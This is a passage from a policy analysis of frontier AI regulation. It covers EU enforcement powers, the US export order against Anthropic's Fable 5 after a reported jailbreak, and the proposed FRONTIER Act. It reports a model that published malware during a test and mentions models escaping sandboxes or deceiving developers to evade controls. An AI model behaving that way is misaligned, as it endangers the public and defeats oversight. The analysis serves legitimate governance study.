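Even if the Commission won the argument, it would still lack some of the tools it needs. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the market, and a company cannot withdraw a model that it has never offered. The Act gives the Commission no power to stop a training run as such. Requiring risk-reducing measures under Article 93 might come close, but the Commission would first have to evaluate the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want somebody to be able to halt large training runs, model releases and agents leaving a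 sandbox. Of these three, the Commission has clear power only over releases.

### The draft procedural rules

On October 12 the Commission published draft rules on how it will conduct some of its cases. They cover access to the evidence, the protection of business secrets and the time the Commission has to impose and collect fines. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies could see parts of the file only through outside advisers. The public could comment until November 9, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

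Despite the timing, these rules govern cases about AI systems, the finished products, and not cases about models. They apply where the same company made both the system and the model inside it, or where the system is part of a very large online platform. The EU gave the Commission direct power over those systems when it amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment included inspection powers that Articles 91 to 93 do not provide, so the AI Office may be able to inspect a company over its chatbot more easily than over the model that runs it.

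The draft would make cases about AI systems more predictable for companies, which would know their rights and the last date on which they could be fined, but it would not help anyone predict which conduct leads to a case.

### Is the flexibility worth its price?

The best reason to leave the responses open is that nobody yet knows which response each indicator level should trigger. The Commission has no risk model, no baseline and only a handful of companies to learn from. If the drafters had tied a response to a test score in 2024, they would have chosen a test that every leading model now passes easily. The Code is easier to update than the Act, so the tiers can change as the technology does.

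Proportionality is another reason to avoid a fixed response. The same article covers Google and Mistral, and a response that Google would barely notice could cripple a smaller company. The Commission can also take account of cooperation, which saves time for a regulator with 40 safety staff. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers had received no request in August because the AI Office had already been in close dialogue with them.

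Virkkunen did not say which companies had received requests, so outsiders could not check whether similar companies were treated alike, and a developer that received one could not tell whether it was under suspicion. The NRC, by contrast, publishes which column of the matrix each reactor is in and explains its departures from the matrix.

The Commission does not have to act, so it can also hold back for reasons unrelated to safety. Uuk summarizes a *Financial Times* report that the EU hopes to win American support for a global AI pact. There is no sign that this has influenced the two cases, but a fixed response would have prevented the suspicion that it did.

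It is harder to say whether the Commission is slow. By December 6, 140 days had passed since OpenAI began to stop its tests, and the Commission had not announced whether it would open a formal case. The NRC allows itself 255 days to rate a finding, so a wait of this length is not unusual for a safety regulator. But reactors change little in 140 days, whereas Anthropic released three models between the end of August and the middle of November. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay in access at three months.

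Cases under the EU's law on online platforms suggest that a full investigation takes far longer. The Commission opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. Between June 9 and November 9, Anthropic released models about 51 days apart on average, a pace of about 14 models in two years. An evaluation or a binding commitment could come sooner than a fine, and either would probably do more good for a fast-moving technology.

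An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, asks the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories, who include several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Verification seems the more urgent demand, because faster escalation based on unverified reports would mostly punish the companies that report candidly.

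The Commission could remove some of the uncertainty without a new law. The Act permits but does not require it to act, so it is free to announce when it normally will. It could publish a short table in which a missed incident deadline leads to a formal request within a week, a second inadequate answer leads to an evaluation, and an incident outside the company's own systems leads to both at once. The Commission could check all three conditions without a risk model, using information it already has.

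Such a table would carry some legal weight. In competition cases, EU courts have held that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines without giving reasons that respect equal treatment. An NRC official who wants to depart from the matrix is in roughly the same position. Developers would still define the tiers, and the table would not settle whether the Act applies to a model before release. But a developer would at least know what to expect in the week after a bad incident.

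## American practice: the order against Claude Fable 5 and the FRONTIER Act

The European Union has a law for frontier models, but the European Commission has not yet ordered one off the market. The United States has no such federal law, but in June 2026 an order from its Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its most capable public model the same day. The department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Six weeks later, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the department suspend models, subject to conditions and time limits.

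### The order of June 12

Three days after releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the public version with stricter safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

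Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The worry seems to have started with a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a jailbreak it feared gave access to the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

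Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a much milder account. The technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

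There were good reasons to worry about the underlying model. In July Anthropic discovered that Mythos 5, running without its safeguards in a test, had published malware that 15 real systems installed. But outsiders cannot judge whether the reported technique unlocked abilities of that kind or only the routine ones that Anthropic describes, because Anthropic is not a neutral source and the government has not published its own evaluation.

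### A disputed legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

He relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The first fits the order badly, because the order covered Canadian office workers as well as Chinese intelligence officers.

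A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet amounts to exporting it. A user of Fable 5 receives answers but not the weights. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

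Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply available to Commerce, which is that access might eventually transfer the technology. A rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But in a similar case, under the export rules, it is not an export to show a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

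On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it a week later, which probably removed the most pressing reason for a court to settle the question.

### Eighteen days

On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the restrictions on both models. They had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

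Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5*, it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the safeguards also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

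Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance abilities in security-sensitive areas and to report jailbreaks quickly. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common score for the severity of a jailbreak and a shared playbook for responding to each level. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* describes this as a standard for triggering countermeasures. The government had issued its order without any published scale, and the order led the industry to start writing one. A regulator could adopt such a scale, but it would have to control the scores itself, because companies have an obvious interest in scoring their own jailbreaks low.

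### Criticism and defense

On June 18, six days after the order, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would have to happen for the order to end (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A company would normally want those answers before it received such an order.

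Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, defended the order at a House hearing reported by S&P Global (2026). He declined to confirm or deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. The letter did not need approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

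Kessler's better argument was about the effect on other developers. An executive order of June 2 had let developers voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. After the action against Anthropic, he said, companies knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that route. On June 26, at the government's request, another developer launched its next models to a small group of partners. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid relies on the same kind of threat, but it has milder steps below the most severe sanction. According to Bove, Politico reported that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive had resisted. If so, the government went directly from a request to a worldwide license requirement.

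The June order was bound to raise suspicion about the government's motives, because the Defense Department had named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the order. Commerce could have reduced the suspicion by publishing its evidence and explaining why comparable models stayed on sale.

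### The FRONTIER Act

Two representatives who signed the June letter, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, were among the six sponsors who introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

The bill was probably still in committee in December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record from September 9, lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

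The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table. The monetary amounts cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report serious incidents; publish a report on each new model |
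| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an auditor every year; report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside verifier for continuous assessment |

The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Grading duties by company size is sensible, because a small developer could not afford a permanent team of verifiers, but it would give careless and careful large companies the same duties.

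### Reports within 72 hours

A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", counted from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The bill names four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

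Only the second requires that someone be harmed, and the NRC's ratings have no such requirement. The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally, so it would largely avoid the argument about unreleased models that the Commission faces in its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. If the 72 hours had begun with OpenAI's alert of July 19, the company's report would have been due on July 22, two days earlier than under the European Code.

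The bill does not define loss of control. A model that left its sandbox for ten minutes before staff shut it down might or might not count, and the company's lawyers would decide first. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The most useful addition would be a definition based on facts, such as any unapproved action on a system outside the company.

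### The outside verifiers

A very large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not edit or veto it first, whereas Anthropic could do so with METR's reviews.

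The verifier's incentives are mixed. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the developer still chooses its verifier and presumably pays it, the same arrangement that made Gujarat's pollution audits nearly worthless. The bill also protects a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it acted with willful misconduct. Losing a license is a serious threat to a firm with only a few possible customers, so license reviews would have to provide most of the discipline that liability provides in other professions.

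Under the bill, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas Campos and colleagues recommend a fixed risk tolerance. A model expected to lead to new medicines could therefore be allowed to carry more risk than a less useful one. That may be the right principle, but two competent verifiers could disagree by a factor of ten about the benefits alone.

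The power to suspend a model would apply from the first day, but the verifiers would also arrive later. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first license to hire a verifier. If everyone used all the time available, this would take about 18 months, in which Anthropic could release roughly ten new models at its recent pace.

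### The power to suspend

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It describes catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping control.

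The power has two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The company can request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. A final order requires a written finding that states the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days and continues only if the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

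Several of these conditions answer the questions that the four representatives asked in June.

| Question about the Fable 5 order | What the bill would require |
|---|---|
| What was the evidence? | The preliminary basis in a provisional order, a full written statement in a final one |
| Did the company have a chance to fix the problem? | Notice and a chance to fix it, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there was no time |
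| What would end the order? | Criteria stated in the order, and a duty to lift it once the company meets them |
| How long would that decision take? | 14 days after the company applies |
| Did other models have the same abilities? | Nothing |

The last row is a gap because the Secretary would not have to compare a company's model with its competitors' before acting. The company could challenge a final order in court as arbitrary, and unequal treatment would be part of its case.

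Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, so under these rules it could have ended without a judge examining the evidence. The hearing would provide an earlier check, but the Secretary would decide the outcome and could choose the hearing officer.

The trigger is also broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of one of the listed disasters. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a distant disaster. Several developers have said they could not rule out their models helping novices make biological weapons. A Secretary who wanted to suspend one of those models could call that a present risk.

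The bill also might not cover another order like the one issued in June. It would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick gave a different reason for the June order, the diversion of the models to foreign military intelligence. If a future Secretary gave the same reason, the company would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive. Congress could close this gap by covering any order that stops the general release of a frontier model on safety or security grounds.

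Breaking an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. At the maximum rate, the total would take 200 days to reach $2 billion, the amount a sanction would have to exceed to deter the hypothetical company. Anyone who willfully breaks an order could also face up to ten years in prison. This is probably the stronger deterrent, because a company cannot treat prison as a cost of doing business.

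### Between a report and a suspension

The Under Secretary must review each 72-hour report, but the bill requires no other response, however serious the incident. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment for a very large developer but gives no equivalent power for smaller ones.

If a verifier examines the incident and finds monitoring inadequate, it recommends repairs. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether the plan is adequate. If the verifier finds it inadequate, the developer must forward that opinion to the Under Secretary, but the bill specifies no step after that. Later regulations could require corrective action, and a large developer that broke its own safety framework could be fined up to $1 million a day. However, a developer with a weak framework could follow it and still be unsafe.

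The bill's next power is suspension, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. A reactor with the same history would have received a White or Yellow finding and a supplemental inspection of a set type. A developer with a serious but not imminent problem would get either correspondence or a shutdown, and a Secretary who thought a shutdown excessive would probably choose correspondence. FINMA faced a similar choice with Credit Suisse.

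Under the emergency section, an order may apply to part of a model's use, to particular people, or only while certain safeguards are missing. Congress could turn these partial restrictions into a middle step by letting the Under Secretary impose them under a lower standard than imminent catastrophe and reserving full suspension for the worst cases.

### The state laws

American developers already have duties under state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. A loss of control or a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI's incident would therefore have to qualify some other way, for instance as deception by the model. New York's RAISE Act,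 whose main duties are due to start in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

The sponsors' guide to the bill, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists these two laws and Illinois' SB 315 as closely related statutes that the bill's clause on state law targets. The clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The word "new" leaves room to argue that laws already in force would survive, although the guide suggests that the sponsors intend otherwise. California's protection for employees falls outside these three subjects, so it would probably remain, which matters because the bill contains no such protection.

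One national rule would spare developers several sets of definitions and deadlines, the "white noise" that Baldwin and Black warn about. But if the federal rule proved too weak, no state could make up for it.

### What rules would have changed

Nearly everything critics complained about in the Fable 5 order came from the lack of a fixed rule, which makes the order a good test of the usual arguments for such rules. The clearest problem was unpredictability. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and then lost the product over a finding of unknown severity. Neither a developer nor the customers who had built their work on the model could have learned from any published document that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a recall.

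Regulators can treat models equally only if they measure them the same way. If GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, a rule based on abilities would have covered both models or neither. If Fable 5 was more dangerous, a published test would have shown it, and the government would have had a much stronger case.

Rules protect regulators from political pressure both to wait and to act. Officials told GAO that the 90-day deadline for closing failed banks helped state regulators resist calls to wait. Regulators of frontier AI could also face pressure to act against a developer, either from a rival or from a government that dislikes the company. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when the risk of another sudden order would be especially costly. A company in that position may give way on matters unrelated to safety. The FRONTIER Act would reduce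 this risk only partly, because the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would make the final decision and could overrule the Under Secretary for AI Security.

Speed is a weaker argument for discretion than its supporters suppose. The June order came three days after Mythos 5's release, faster than almost any rule that required a measurement could have worked. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had discretion, and they took months over a draft agreement. How fast discretion works depends largely on whether a senior official wants to act, and a rule would mainly help when none does.

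### Where rules go wrong

Thresholds become outdated, and the FRONTIER Act's would do so in a particularly awkward way. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's example of a normal year has algorithmic efficiency tripling, so developers need a third as much computing to get the same result:

- this year: 10^26 operations
- next year: 10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25
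- the year after: 10^26 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

After two years, a company could build a model as capable as one covered today and have no duties under the bill, not even to report incidents. A threshold that can only be raised suits lawmakers who worry mainly about burdening small companies. It would fail the public if dangerous abilities became cheap to develop, because more companies would then have them.

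Companies would also adjust their behavior to stay on the safe side of a threshold. Sometimes a regulator should welcome this, as when banks hold extra capital to stay clear of one. But a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is hardly any safer than one trained with 10^26. A developer could also train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, and the bill's count of operations does not explicitly include the computing used to produce those answers. Such adjustments do the least harm when the threshold is based on the hazard itself or the safeguards against it.

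The third objection is that a rule moves judgment somewhere else. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede this about their own completion rule, and it is also true of the FRONTIER Act, under which somebody must decide what loss of control means, whether benefits outweigh risks, and when a risk is imminent. Whoever writes the test or picks the verifier gains much of the power that the official gave up. The shift can still be worthwhile, because people can argue about a definition before they know which company it will hurt, whereas Anthropic had to argue its case after its product had been switched off.

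### Two kinds of error

Any trigger will sometimes stop a safe model and sometimes miss a dangerous one. An invented example shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports of jailbreaks and rates each from 0 to 10 on a common severity scale. Five would each lead to a $5 billion cyberattack if the model stayed on sale, and the other 95 are harmless. A suspension prevents the attack but costs $200 million in lost business and disruption.

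| Rule | Attacks missed | Needless suspensions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never suspend | 5 | 0 | $25 billion |
| Suspend at 9 or above | 3 | 2 | $15.8 billion |
| Suspend at 7 or above | 1 | 10 | $7.8 billion |
| Suspend at 5 or above | 0 | 40 | $9 billion |

The totals include the justified suspensions. In the third row, for instance, 14 suspensions cost $2.8 billion and the missed attack costs $5 billion.

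The rule at 7 does best, even though it stops ten safe models and misses one attack. The ranking depends on the size of the harm. If each attack cost $10 billion, the strictest rule would be the cheapest. If each cost $1 billion, the strictest rule would cost $9 billion and never suspending only $5 billion. The general condition is:

suspend when: chance of an attack × cost of the attack > cost of the suspension

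If an attack would cost $5 billion, a $200 million suspension breaks even when the chance that a report is dangerous is 4% ($200 million ÷ $5 billion). One of the 31 reports rated 5 or 6 is dangerous, or about 3%, so suspending in response to all of them costs slightly more than it saves.

A cheaper response changes the answer much more than a better threshold would. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million to send risky requests to a weaker model while investigators examine the report, and that this prevents the attack in the meantime. The break-even chance falls to 0.2%. Requiring this step for all 45 reports rated 5 or above would cost $450 million. If investigators then suspended the five dangerous models and wrongly suspended four safe ones, the suspensions would add $1.8 billion, bringing the total to $2.25 billion with no missed attacks. If they wrongly cleared one of the dangerous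 models, the total would be $7.05 billion, only slightly less than under the automatic rule.

This resembles what Anthropic eventually did with its new filter, and Commerce could perhaps have asked for it on June 12. The example assumes that the restriction holds while the investigators work. That would be a bad assumption for a universal jailbreak and even worse for stolen weights, so in those cases a regulator would have to suspend first.

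An unnecessary suspension is also harder to notice than a missed attack, because no attack follows a suspension whether or not the model was dangerous. Officials can therefore always believe that they prevented one. Unless they write down what they expected and why, nobody can learn whether their suspensions are justified.

### Hybrid designs

One option is to make mild responses automatic and leave severe ones to judgment, as the Action Matrix does. A modest change to the FRONTIER Act would do much to achieve this for AI. The bill says the Under Secretary "may" order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, but it could require one by default, with exceptions.

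The word "unless" would let an official skip the assessment after a trivial incident, or do more than the minimum after a frightening one. The official would have to record the reasons and get a superior's approval, as NRC officials do when they depart from the matrix. Under such a rule, Commerce would have had to explain in June why a narrow jailbreak justified a worldwide recall. Secrecy is a weaker obstacle than it seems, because the bill already lets the Secretary send Congress classified details in a separate annex. If a regulator departed from the table in most cases, either the table or the officials would be at fault, and the published record would help show which.

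Companies would have a reason to interpret "incident" narrowly if every report brought an assessment. The minimum response should therefore be light for an honest company, perhaps an outside verifier spending a few days reading the relevant logs, and much heavier for a company that hid the incident.

The FRONTIER Act is right to make emergency orders expire, because the government then has to gather evidence to keep restricting a company. When a threshold expires, however, the public loses a protection, so delay would favor whoever opposes the rule. The computing threshold could instead fall by a factor of three each year unless the Under Secretary published reasons for keeping it where it is. In two years it would reach roughly the level at which the EU's rules now begin. More companies would then have to report incidents, but the tiers based on revenue and spending would still exempt small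 ones from the expensive duties.

A falling threshold could fall too far if progress in efficiency slowed, and would then cover models that everyone had come to regard as harmless. That mistake would do little harm, because the lowest tier's duties are mainly to report incidents and publish a description of each model, and an official could raise the threshold again by publishing reasons. If a threshold can only rise, lowering one that is too high would take an act of Congress.
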